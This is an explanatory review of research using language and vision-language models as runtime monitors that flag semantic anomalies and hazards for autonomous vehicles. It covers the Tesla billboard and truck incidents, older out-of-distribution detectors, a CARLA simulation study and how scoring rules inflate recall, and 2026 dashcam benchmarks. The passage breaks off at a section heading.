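# Vision-language and large language models as semantic anomaly detectors for robots and vehicles

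## What is a semantic anomaly, and why ask a language model about it?

Robots and self-driving vehicles rely on software trained on examples, and they regularly encounter scenes that the examples did not cover. A runtime monitor, which is separate from the driving system, watches the machine as it operates and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. Since 2023, researchers have built runtime monitors around large pretrained models of the kind used in chatbots. The monitor gives the model the current scene, as text or an image, and asks whether anything in it is abnormal or dangerous for the task. After an alarm, the machine can slow down, stop or hand control to a person.

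Much of this work concerns semantic anomalies, in which each part of the scene is familiar but the combination can mislead the robot. Two incidents with Tesla cars in 2021 became the standard examples.

### Traffic lights on a truck, a stop sign on a billboard

The first incident involved a Tesla Model 3 travelling on a highway at around 80 miles per hour with the Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. The car's display showed a constant stream of traffic lights along the road. The driver posted the footage online, then a second video explaining that the truck ahead was hauling deactivated traffic lights. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 2 June 2021 (*Incident 533*). Accounts differ on how the car reacted. *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, an article on the technology news site Futurism, reports that it never seemed to brake hard. *Semantic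 Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023), the paper that gave this line of research its name, reports that such lights caused Autopilot to disengage.

The billboard case came a few weeks earlier and had a clearer physical effect. Andy Weedman's Model 3 kept braking hard on the same stretch of road, which had no stop sign. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* describes a video in which the car brakes from 35 miles per hour to a standstill in its lane. The cause was a large picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard, put up to remind drivers to stop for school buses.

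In both cases the detection itself was arguably correct. The objects on the truck were traffic lights, and the billboard did show a stop sign. The Jalopnik article *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* even called it impressive that the car recognised the sign on an unlit billboard. The car was also right to obey signs in general. Tesla's manual page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* explains that the feature works primarily from the cameras, with map data improving its accuracy, so a sign in front of the camera would naturally carry a lot of weight. The missing step was to relate the object to its surroundings, for example by recognising that a traffic light lying on a truck does not control traffic. Elhafsi and colleagues point out that common training data does not teach this step, since BDD100K, a widely used collection of driving images, does not distinguish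 working traffic lights from those a driver should disregard.

Jalopnik noted that training the car to ignore signs on billboards might make it ignore a real stop sign standing in front of a billboard. The training would also fix only one of an unlimited number of odd combinations, and only after a failure.

Elhafsi and colleagues therefore define semantic anomalies at the level of the whole system, as unusual combinations of individually ordinary observations. Both Tesla cases involve a false threat, but a system can also mistake a real hazard for something harmless. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a water-filled fire hose lying across a lane at a fire scene. The hose resembles flat debris, and a car may drive over it. The paper's catalogue of 112 scenarios covers both kinds of error,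 and 42 of the scenarios derive from documented incidents. These include robotaxis interfering with firefighters, an automated vehicle passing a school bus that was signalling traffic to stop, and a failure on a flooded road that led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles.

The same paper uses a narrower definition, which applies to the vehicle's action in the scene. Under this definition, driving past the picture of a stop sign is normal and braking for it is an anomaly. In the older, broader usage, the scene itself is the anomaly, even if the car handles it correctly.

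### How older detectors work

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those a system met in training or testing. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, observe that the term has no generally agreed precise definition. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the range of meanings with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions engineers designed the car for. A rare European sign, present in only a few training images, is within those conditions, but the detector may not have learned to recognize it.

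Detectors for such inputs existed long before anyone used a language model for this task. Most compute a score for each new image and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

Distance-based detectors compare the image with past data. Comparing raw pixels works badly, so the detector uses embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents an image or a text, such that similar contents lie close together. Engineers store the embeddings of many ordinary images and measure how far a new one lies from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

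D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where x is the new embedding, μ is the average of the ordinary ones and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. The formula gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where ordinary images hardly vary. Density-based detectors are closely related. They fit a probability model to the ordinary data and flag inputs that the model rates as improbable, although the survey *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) cautions that such models sometimes rate OOD inputs as the more probable ones.

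A second family relies on the model's own uncertainty. An image classifier gives every possible label a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. If the largest share is small, the detector raises an alarm. Other versions train several copies of the network and measure how much their answers differ. However, networks can be wrong with high confidence, and Sinha and colleagues note that this often happens with softmax outputs on OOD inputs.

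The third principle is reconstruction. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. After training on ordinary images, it rebuilds similar ones well. The detector adds up the squared pixel differences between the original and the rebuilt image. This method assumes that the network will rebuild unfamiliar inputs poorly, an assumption that *PaRCE* (2024), a paper on image classifiers, states openly.

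The threshold also usually comes from ordinary data. Elhafsi and colleagues, for instance, set it for their comparison detectors so that 95% of ordinary observations fell below it, which means that about one ordinary observation in twenty would trigger a false alarm.

The billboard can slip past all of these detectors. A street with a billboard looks much like other streets with billboards, so its embedding may lie close to the stored ones. The object detector correctly assigns high confidence to "stop sign". The autoencoder has been trained on both red octagons and advertising boards. Elhafsi and colleagues add that even a perception system with perfect estimates of its own uncertainty could detect the pictured sign without any warning, because the mistake lies in what the car does with the detection. Older detectors will still flag some semantic anomalies, for example when the truck carrying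 the lights also has an odd shape, but they are then responding to the truck's appearance and would flag it without the lights too.

More generally, a model may handle some OOD inputs well and fail on inputs that resemble its training data, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. A component can also work correctly while the robot is heading into danger. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) describe an aircraft that locates its landing pad with high confidence even though the pad is on the roof of a burning building.

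### What a pretrained model adds, and what it lacks

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and can read and write text. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images or video as input. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical VLM works. An encoder cuts each video frame into small patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. A small connecting network merges neighbouring patches and converts them into the format the language model uses for words. The model then processes the patches and the written question as a single sequence and generates an answer, which the monitor can restrict to one word, "Normal" or "Anomaly". Some VLMs, such as CLIP, only score how well an image and a text match. They turn each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the two, typically by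 cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

Runwal and colleagues point out that an older detector that works on pixels can mark a patch of road as unusual texture, but its score does not distinguish a pothole from a shadow or a construction zone. A VLM can name the object and describe how it relates to the rest of the scene, and semantic anomalies depend on those relations.

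Elhafsi and colleagues argue for pretrained models on two grounds: their breadth of knowledge and the shortage of data on anomalies. People recognise at a glance that traffic lights loaded on a truck are cargo, and a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has plausibly absorbed the facts behind such judgements, such as that trucks carry goods and billboards carry pictures. Conventional detectors need the robot's training data, recorded failures or specialist knowledge of the domain, and semantic anomalies are by definition too rare to collect in quantity. A pretrained model can work from a description of the task, without examples of failure. The first monitor of this kind did little more than pass an LLM a written list of what the car's camera had detected.

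Proponents of this argument acknowledge that knowing what is normal on a road is not enough to predict what will cause a particular car to make errors. If a car's software already filters out signs on billboards, a billboard is harmless to that car, but a model without this information may flag it every time. A low sun is normal, but it may blind one car's camera. The monitor that Elhafsi and colleagues built had no access to the robot's internal processes, and its only information about the robot's abilities came from the instructions and worked examples in the prompt. Engineers have to write these by hand for each system, they can leave things out, and the text can become outdated when the robot's software changes. Sinha and colleagues caution in their 2024 paper that trying to fix this with additional training on the robot's own data often makes models perform worse on unfamiliar inputs,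 which are the ones that matter here.

### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

A monitor's designers also have to decide what should set it off. A hazard is something that could cause physical harm in the current task, whether or not it is unusual. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, base their definition of a hazard on that of the US workplace safety agency OSHA, and define an anomaly as a violation of what one expects of a scene's layout, function or context. They treat the two as independent properties, which gives four kinds of scene. In driving, these might be:

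| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | Parked cars along a quiet street | A child running into the road after a ball |
| **Unusual** | A truck in the next lane carrying switched-off traffic lights | A loose horse on a motorway |

An alarm for anything unusual would go off for the truck but not for the child. Later tests address whether pretrained models can distinguish the two properties.

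The truck's place in the table may seem odd, since scenes like it motivated the field. The lights on it are harmless in themselves, but the car could cause harm by stopping for them at highway speed. A semantic anomaly can therefore deserve an alarm without being a hazard in itself, and a study's results depend on which of the two it counts. Some hazards also matter more than others. Sinha and colleagues noted in 2022 that a delivery drone is less likely to crash if it fails to detect a distant bird than if it fails to detect a nearby tree.

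### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor for hazards examines 1,000 road scenes, of which 50 contain a hazard. The counts are invented:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard present** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **No hazard** | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real hazards that the monitor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of normal scenes that it wrongly flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Lowering the alarm threshold generally raises both, so a high recall means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

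Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Here the monitor raised 135 alarms, of which 40 were correct, so its precision was about 30%. Unlike the first two measures, precision depends on how common hazards are in the data. With the same recall and false positive rate, but hazards in half of the scenes, precision would be 89%. With a hazard in one scene out of 1,000, which is closer to everyday driving, it would fall below 1%. Many test collections contain far more hazards than a real road does, so precision measured on them does not predict precision on the road.

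Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, has a similar problem, because it is 89.5% for this monitor and 95% for one that never raises an alarm. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging recall with the share of normal scenes that the monitor does not flag. The example monitor scores (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%, while the one that never raises an alarm scores 50%.

Finally, researchers have to choose whether to count each image or each event as one case. Suppose a monitor checks two images per second, a hazard stays in view for ten seconds, and the monitor flags it in a single image. Recall is 5% per image but 100% per event. The choice matters just as much for false alarms, since a 10% false positive rate per image at two images per second produces about 720 false alarms in an hour of uneventful driving.

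## How does a language model judge a scene from a written description?

In 2023, Elhafsi and colleagues built the first monitor of its kind, which uses two models. A vision model turns a camera image into a list of short phrases, and an LLM reads the list and decides whether anything on it could lead the car into a mistake. The LLM, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, could read only text, so it never received the image. Other researchers kept the design but used different models. For example, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested several newer LLMs on scene descriptions and also had each one report its confidence.

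### From camera frame to verdict

The monitor takes a frame from the car's camera twice a second and passes it to OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary object detector. The user of such a detector lists the objects to find as text and can change the list for every image, whereas an ordinary detector can find only the types of object on a fixed list from its training.

*Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2022) describes OWL-ViT, which looks for objects in an image that match a list of phrases. A text encoder converts each phrase into an embedding. An image encoder converts the image into several hundred embeddings, each with the coordinates of a box around a possible object. The detector then estimates the probability that each phrase describes the contents of each box. Because the two encoders work independently, the list can include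 thousands of phrases without much extra computation per image.

Elhafsi and colleagues wrote their list by pairing many kinds of object, from vehicles to scenery, with phrases about context, such as "near the road" or "on the bridge". These pairings are essential because if OWL-ViT reports only "traffic light" when the camera shows a truck carrying one, the LLM has nothing unusual to find. OWL-ViT can return only phrases on its list, so the people who write the list have to include words for the odd combination. This is easier for billboards than for a combination nobody has thought of.

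A program then inserts the detected phrases into a prompt. The prompt casts the LLM as the fault monitor of an autonomous vehicle, with the job of identifying anything that could make the vehicle act unsafely, act unpredictably or break traffic rules. For each object, the LLM has to answer four questions:

1. Is it common to see this while driving?
2. Can it influence what the vehicle does?
3. Can the vehicle drive safely with it there?
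4. Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres?

The LLM labels each object as normal or anomalous and finally gives a label to the whole scene. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before the verdict in this way is known as chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt also contains a complete worked example, a technique called few-shot prompting. The scene in the example has three objects, and Elhafsi and colleagues supplied the answers themselves. In shortened form:

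| | Cyclist on the sidewalk | Car on the road | Pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, a balloon is a reasonable thing to carry |
| **Can influence the vehicle?** | No, the cyclist is off the road | Yes, the vehicle must avoid a collision | Yes, the vehicle may take the balloon for a green light |
| **Safe to drive?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Can cause unsafe manoeuvres?** | No | No | Yes, the vehicle may drive on at a red light |
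| **Label** | Normal | Normal | Anomaly |

The balloon is labeled an "anomaly", so the whole scene is too. The balloon gets this label because of the mistake the car might make, even though the answer to the frequency question is that balloons are fairly common. A search for rare objects would not flag the balloon, and neither would a search for hazards, since a balloon cannot hurt anyone.

The example also gives the LLM a strong hint by showing that cars can mistake harmless objects for traffic signals. Most of the anomalies in the test were mistakes of that type. Elhafsi and colleagues noticed that the LLM's explanations often closely followed the example's reasoning.

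### The driving test in CARLA

Elhafsi and colleagues tested the monitor in CARLA, an open driving simulator that many later studies also use. Their simulated car followed a set route and obeyed stop signs and traffic lights. It received information about the simulator's built-in signs and lights directly from the simulator. To detect any others, it ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on images from a single forward-facing camera. A picture of a stop sign could therefore stop the car at the point on its route nearest the picture.

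The team built 69 scenarios by hand and distributed them over all of CARLA's public maps, from suburbs to highways. They fall into five classes:

- ordinary stop signs (10 scenarios)
- ordinary traffic lights (10)
- a billboard or poster showing a stop sign (16)
- a truck transporting a traffic light (18)
- a strange object in the next lane, namely an airplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train (15)

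According to Elhafsi and colleagues, all of the anomalies made the car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway, so detecting them would have had a practical benefit.

The drives produced 50 anomalies, each a whole period during which the odd object was in view, and 1,585 normal observations, each a single frame. In the table, the normal frames for the three anomalous classes come from the parts of the drive when the odd object was out of view. The last column gives the result of a second run, in which the LLM received correct scene descriptions instead of OWL-ViT's.

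| Scenario class | Anomalies | Normal frames | Recall | False positive rate | False positive rate, correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop signs | 0 | 309 | – | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary traffic lights | 0 | 494 | – | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 16 | 248 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Traffic light on a truck | 19 | 197 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Strange object | 15 | 337 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
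| **All** | 50 | 1,585 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

With OWL-ViT's descriptions, the monitor missed four of the 50 anomalies (one billboard and three trucks), for a recall of 0.92. Because the sample is small, a 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from roughly 0.81 to 0.97.

The result is weaker on false alarms. On drives past ordinary traffic lights, the monitor raised an alarm in almost half the frames. These drives supplied less than a third of the normal frames but, by the rates in the table, nearly two-thirds of all false alarms. These errors matter because a monitor for semantic anomalies has to distinguish a working traffic light from one on a truck.

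### Wrong descriptions, and wrong judgements of correct ones

Elhafsi and colleagues traced most of the errors to OWL-ViT, which was trained on real photographs. CARLA's rendered images look somewhat different. The detector sometimes detected objects that were not there, and it often added "on a billboard" to its descriptions of scenes without one. In one case it labeled a real stop sign as an image of a stop sign on a billboard. The team suspected that the lighting made the background look flat. If an LLM raises an alarm in response to such a phrase, the error is in the description it was given, since the alarm is a sensible response to that text.

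The simulator may not be the only cause. *The devil is in the fine-grained details* (2023) tested open-vocabulary detectors on lists of very similar phrases that differed in details such as an object's colour or material, and found that the detectors had serious trouble choosing the right one. "Stop sign" and "image of a stop sign" are also very similar, so real photographs could plausibly cause some of the same confusion.

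In the run with correct descriptions, recall rose from 0.92 to 1.0, and the overall false positive rate fell from 0.22 to 0.08. (The paper's rates for the individual classes average to about 0.07, a small inconsistency.) Better descriptions thus removed all of the misses and nearly two-thirds of the false alarms.

In 2024, Sinha and colleagues found the same dependence in a different type of monitor, which compares the embeddings of scene descriptions. They tested it on the stop-sign and traffic-light scenarios from the same CARLA data. Their best version had an accuracy of 0.70 with OWL-ViT's raw descriptions, and 0.94 after they deleted false detections and added missing ones. They acknowledged that nobody could make these corrections on a moving vehicle, and presented the higher figure as an indication of what would be possible with a reliable detector.

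Even that reading gives the LLM a little too much credit, because a correct description includes the relations between objects as well as their names. A phrase such as "truck carrying a traffic light" already states the relation that makes the scene odd, so the LLM only has to judge whether it matters. Recognising the relation in the image is a large part of the problem, and the LLM did not have to do that in the second run.

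Ordinary traffic lights still had the highest false positive rate, at 0.15. Elhafsi and colleagues give several examples of poor judgement by the LLM. It flagged "a building by the road" because the building could block the car's view, although it accepted the same phrase as normal scenery in other frames. It also flagged a "house on the sidewalk", apparently taking the phrase to mean that the house stood on the pavement and obstructed the road. The phrase was ambiguous, but the image would have shown where the house stood.

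In a more worrying missed detection, OWL-ViT correctly reported an image of a stop sign on a billboard, but the LLM classified it as normal on the grounds that an autonomous vehicle should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. The monitor was supposed to catch exactly this mistake. The verdict changed when the researchers reordered the objects in the prompt.

### Comparison with two older detectors

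Elhafsi and colleagues ran two conventional anomaly detectors on the same drives. Both worked on DETR, an object detector trained on the same images as the car's object detector. The first, SCOD (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021), measures a trained network's uncertainty. It considers small changes to the network's weights that would hardly affect its predictions on the training data. If such changes would noticeably alter the prediction for a new image, the training data did not determine that prediction, and SCOD gives the image a high score. The second detector used the Mahalanobis distance.

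| Detector | Recall, billboards | Recall, trucks | Recall, strange objects | Recall, all | False positive rate, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM monitor | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| SCOD | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

The Mahalanobis distance is the more informative comparison because its overall false positive rate was almost the same as the LLM's, yet it detected about half as many anomalies. SCOD's threshold allowed far fewer false alarms, so the gap between SCOD's 0.30 and the LLM's 0.92 somewhat exaggerates the difference in ability.

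The detectors also differed in where their false alarms occurred, which the overall rates do not show. On the ordinary drives, the thresholds limited both older detectors to false alarms on 5% of frames. On the anomalous drives, while nothing odd was in view, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 37% of frames and the LLM 12%. The Mahalanobis detector had been fitted to frames from the ordinary drives and was probably reacting to unfamiliar surroundings. Most of the LLM's false alarms occurred at ordinary traffic lights.

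The exceptions in the table fit what each detector measures. SCOD did fairly well on trucks because the truck in these scenes was a simulated Tesla Cybertruck, which the car's perception software often failed to recognise at all. The Mahalanobis distance did best on strange objects, and Elhafsi and colleagues point out that the simulated elephants and boats looked like cartoons. The LLM had its clearest advantage over SCOD and the Mahalanobis distance together on the billboards, which looked the most ordinary.

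For errors in the car's own object detection, the ranking reversed. The team checked whether each monitor raised an alarm on the ordinary drives when the object detector drew a wrong box or mislabeled an object. They loosened the thresholds of the older detectors until the false positive rate was roughly 50%.

| Detector | Recall on detection errors | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SCOD | 0.80 | 0.46 |
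| Mahalanobis distance | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| LLM monitor | 0.09 | 0.42 |

Only SCOD did better than chance. A monitor that raised alarms at random on half of the frames would catch about half of the errors. The LLM raised alarms less often when the car's detector was wrong than when it was right, so its alarms were not useful for catching the detector's errors. This is because the LLM does not have access to the detector's output. If the detector misses a pedestrian whom OWL-ViT describes correctly, the LLM receives a description of an ordinary pedestrian, with no sign of the error.

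Elhafsi and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of monitor complement each other and could run side by side, though the car would then have to deal with false alarms from both. They also tried an LLM monitor on a robot arm to see whether its warnings predicted the robot's failures.

### One alarm was enough for a hit

The recall of 0.92 depends on a generous scoring rule. Elhafsi and colleagues counted detections per event, so one alarm on any frame of the event was enough, but they counted false alarms per frame. The monitor therefore had several chances to detect each anomaly, which can raise the score of even a monitor that ignores the scene.

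A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much. Suppose a monitor ignores the image and raises an alarm on each frame at random with probability q, independently of the other frames. If an anomaly stays in view for n frames, the probability of at least one alarm is

P(hit) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.22, the LLM monitor's overall false positive rate, and n = 10, this gives 1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92. Ten frames correspond to five seconds of driving. A random monitor could thus match both of the headline figures, 0.92 and 0.22. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

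| Frames in view | Random alarms on 22% of frames | Random alarms on 12% of frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The 12% column is arguably the fairer comparison, because 12% was the LLM's false positive rate on the drives that contained anomalies. Elhafsi and colleagues do not report how long the anomalies stayed in view, so we cannot tell which row applies.

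Researchers who study anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings, know this problem well. Many of them used a rule called point adjustment, which counts every time step of an anomalous period as correctly detected if a single alarm falls within it. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that random scores could appear to match state-of-the-art performance under this rule. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested measures since proposed as replacements. A random detector could not exploit any of them in a single run, but the best of several random runs scored highly on some. The rule in the CARLA experiment is milder than point adjustment because it counts each period only once, but it has the same basic weakness.

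Luck does not explain the whole result, however. The older detectors had the same number of chances to catch each anomaly. If they had ten independent chances per anomaly, the Mahalanobis detector, with false alarms on 21% of frames, should have reached a recall of about 0.91 by luck alone, but it reached only 0.48. Either the anomalies were in view for less time than assumed, or alarms came in clusters because neighbouring frames look alike, so ten frames gave far fewer than ten independent chances. In both cases, the calculation overstates what a random monitor would have achieved.

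The run with correct descriptions is even harder to attribute to luck. A random monitor with fewer false alarms also catches fewer anomalies, and one that flagged 8% of frames would catch about 57% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten frames. The LLM caught all 50 with a false positive rate of 8%, so its alarms clearly carried information about the scene, at least when the description was correct. It is less certain how much information they carried with OWL-ViT's descriptions, and per-frame recall would have helped to settle this.

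The rule also has a reasonable justification, since a car needs only one warning about a billboard and nine more add little. But the warning has to come early enough to be useful, and the rule gives full credit even for an alarm on the last frame before the car passes the object. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of scoring methods for time series, describes a stricter version that counts a detection only if the alarm comes within a set number of steps after the anomaly begins. This limit also makes it much harder to score well by guessing.

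At two frames per second, the monitor examines 120 frames a minute, so a false positive rate of 0.22 means about 26 false alarms a minute, or one every two to three seconds. At ordinary traffic lights, the figure would be about 55 a minute. Even with correct descriptions, it would be close to ten. These frames came from drives built around signs, signals and odd objects, so the rate on an empty road could be lower. But no car could brake, and no human supervisor could respond, nearly this often. A designer could require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but that would delay the reaction and probably cause the monitor to miss some anomalies.

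### Giving the model the image instead

Elhafsi and colleagues expected that models able to take images directly would lose less information than a list of phrases does. Sinha and colleagues tested this in 2024 on the stop-sign and traffic-light scenarios, with GPT-4 for text and its image-reading version GPT-4V:

| Model | Input | Written reasoning | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
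| The 2023 monitor | Description | Yes | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | Description | No | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4V | Image | No | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4V | Image | Yes | 0.89 | 0.10 |

When the models answered without written reasoning, switching from descriptions to images increased both recall and false alarms. With written reasoning, GPT-4V matched the recall of the 2023 monitor and had well under half its false positive rate. Part of that improvement may come from the newer model.

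In November 2026, Adejumo and colleagues returned to the problem of stop signs in pictures and traffic lights being transported, using the open model Qwen3.8-27B and artificially generated video. Their monitor predicts what the car should do, then compares that with what the car did. It gives one verdict per clip, so repeated chances to flag the same clip cannot inflate its score. On 235 clips, it had a recall of 0.77 and a false positive rate of 0.12.

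Their test also included ignored hazards, which the 2023 experiment did not. A variant of the monitor that used hand-marked decision times detected 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to a false threat, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard.

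## How well do models detect hazards in real road images and video?

Models might do better on real photographs and video than in simulation, since Elhafsi and colleagues traced many of their monitor's errors to CARLA's rendered images. But real footage is harder to label. Researchers using a simulator place the anomaly themselves and know when it is in view. With a recorded drive, someone has to decide afterwards what counted as a hazard and when it began, and people often disagree. Researchers also need footage of ordinary driving for comparison, and several studies include little or none.

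### Tests with few or no ordinary scenes

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* applied the two-step method of the CARLA experiment to 12 real scenes of kinds that had caused automated vehicles to fail. The paper lists how confident each of four open models was that the scene was anomalous, in percent:

| Scene | Mixtral-8x7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
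|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of cyclists on the back of a car | 5 | 10 | 6 | 90 |
| Truck carrying inactive traffic lights | 85 | 60 | 18 | 85 |
| Stop signs printed on a truck | 90 | 14 | 45 | 95 |
| Officer directing traffic by hand | 85 | 5 | 82 | 10 |
| Printed backdrop of a road, placed across the road | 90 | 90 | 85 | 95 |
| **Scenes scored above 50, out of 12** | 10 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

The models received identical descriptions but often disagreed completely. The counts in the last row, which are not in the paper, show how many scenes each model would have flagged at an alarm threshold of 50%. They are probably too favourable, because the researchers had added phrases written for these scenes, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", to OWL-ViT's list. The test also had no ordinary scenes, so a model that called everything anomalous would have scored 12 out of 12.

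The same gap appeared in a much larger test. Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, collected 1,709 dashcam clips, each showing a collision, a near miss or another rare event. They gave 25 video models 16 frames from each clip. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, flagged something unusual or dangerous in 97.8% of the clips, but its explanation gave the right cause, road users and timing in only 46.5%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash flagged 94.9% of the clips and explained 39.6% correctly.

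GPT-5 therefore flagged about half of the clips without identifying what was wrong. Such an alarm could still be useful, because it could make the car slow down in time. But it is weak evidence that the model recognised the hazard, and because the test included no ordinary clips, it doesn't show how often GPT-5 would also flag an uneventful drive.

A test set with only a few ordinary scenes is still a weak test of hazard detection. In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) labeled 500 road images from Bangladesh and found a major hazard in 445. Three small open VLMs judged the presence of a hazard correctly in 88.0% to 89.2% of the images, about the same as the 89.0% they would have scored by answering "hazard" every time.

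The study's more detailed labels, for timing and severity, are more informative. In 404 images the hazard was latent, meaning that the warning sign was visible but the danger might only develop later, as when a bus blocks the view of the road ahead. The models had to say whether the risk was immediate, latent, both or absent. The best model, InternVL3-8B, was right in 12.4% of the images. MiniCPM-V-4.6 was right in 1.6% and never answered "latent". InternVL3-8B also failed to give the top severity rating to any of the 58 images that deserved it. These labels are partly a matter of opinion, however. One person labeled each image and two reviewers checked it, so the study doesn't measure how often independent annotators would agree.

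Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026), in *SENSE-VAD*, studied anomalous social situations, such as a child running away from a guardian. When asked whether anything dangerous or unusual was happening, Qwen3-VL-4B reported danger in all 220 anomalous frames and all 80 normal ones, so its recall and false positive rate were both 100%. A test without ordinary scenes could not detect this behaviour. Nearly all of the anomalies came from the CARLA simulator, and the whole dataset has only six real clips, so the result does not show how the model performs on real footage.

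### Warning before the accident

A useful monitor has to warn early enough, but not before there is a reason to. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 201 real driving clips that end in an accident and 105 ordinary drives. Every 0.3 seconds, the model received the latest three seconds of video and decided whether to warn. Annotators marked the first frame in which the visible evidence justified a warning. The table shows the share of accident clips in which each of three leading models from early 2026 met increasingly strict criteria. Warnings less than a second before the accident did not count.

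| Criterion | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any warning | 98.0% | 84.6% | 53.2% |
| Any warning after the hazard became visible | 77.6% | 72.1% | 38.8% |
| First warning came after the hazard became visible | 8.5% | 12.4% | 16.4% |
| First warning was on time and named the right hazard | 3.5% | 6.5% | 9.5% |

The models' ranking reverses between the first row and the last. Gemini 3.1 Pro warned in almost every clip, but its first warning usually came before there was a hazard.

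Claude Opus 4.7 raised at least one false alarm on 81.9% of the ordinary drives and averaged 38.9 false alarms per drive. The drives averaged 36 seconds, enough for about 120 decisions, so roughly a third of the model's decisions were false alarms. At that rate, some warnings will fall in the right few seconds by chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary traffic and the moments before a crash look too similar for these models to tell apart, since the same models did better in homes, where hazards such as open flames stand out.

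The stricter criteria may somewhat understate the models' performance. Annotators who were unsure when a hazard began chose the later moment, so a sensible early warning could count as a mistake.

### Models from the second half of 2026

*Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, on 925 real clips, mostly of driving. Three people did the same task on 180 of the clips, watching the same five-second excerpts without knowing how the clips ended.

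In 29% of the accident clips from the main driving collection, most of the human raters first warned before the marked start of the hazard. Raters also gave false alarms on 13% of excerpts from clips without any hazard. Across all the hazard clips they rated, they warned in 25% of cases one second before the marked start and in 84% of cases half a second before the accident.

Some models warned earlier than people did, while others warned later or not at all. One second before the marked start, Claude Opus 5.5 warned in 57% of the clips. Half a second before the accident, Kimi-K3.1-Pro warned in only 59% and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL in 19%.

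Vasileva also compared each model's risk ratings just before and just after the marked start of the hazard. The score is the share of clips in which the later rating was higher, with ties counted as half, so ratings unrelated to the hazard would score 0.5. The three human raters averaged 0.73. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.06 lower, about level with the weakest rater, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.14 lower.

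In another experiment, Vasileva used a video editor to erase the road user involved in the accident from 207 clips. This reduced the warning rate half a second before the accident by 16 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. The warnings therefore depended at least partly on the hazard itself, and for some models heavily.

These results cannot show how much the models improved during 2026, because Zhao and colleagues used shorter excerpts, gave the models a summary of earlier events and scored the warnings differently. All the other rates in this section are for models released between 2023 and the first half of 2026, many of them small models.

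### What fine-tuning gains, and what it may cost

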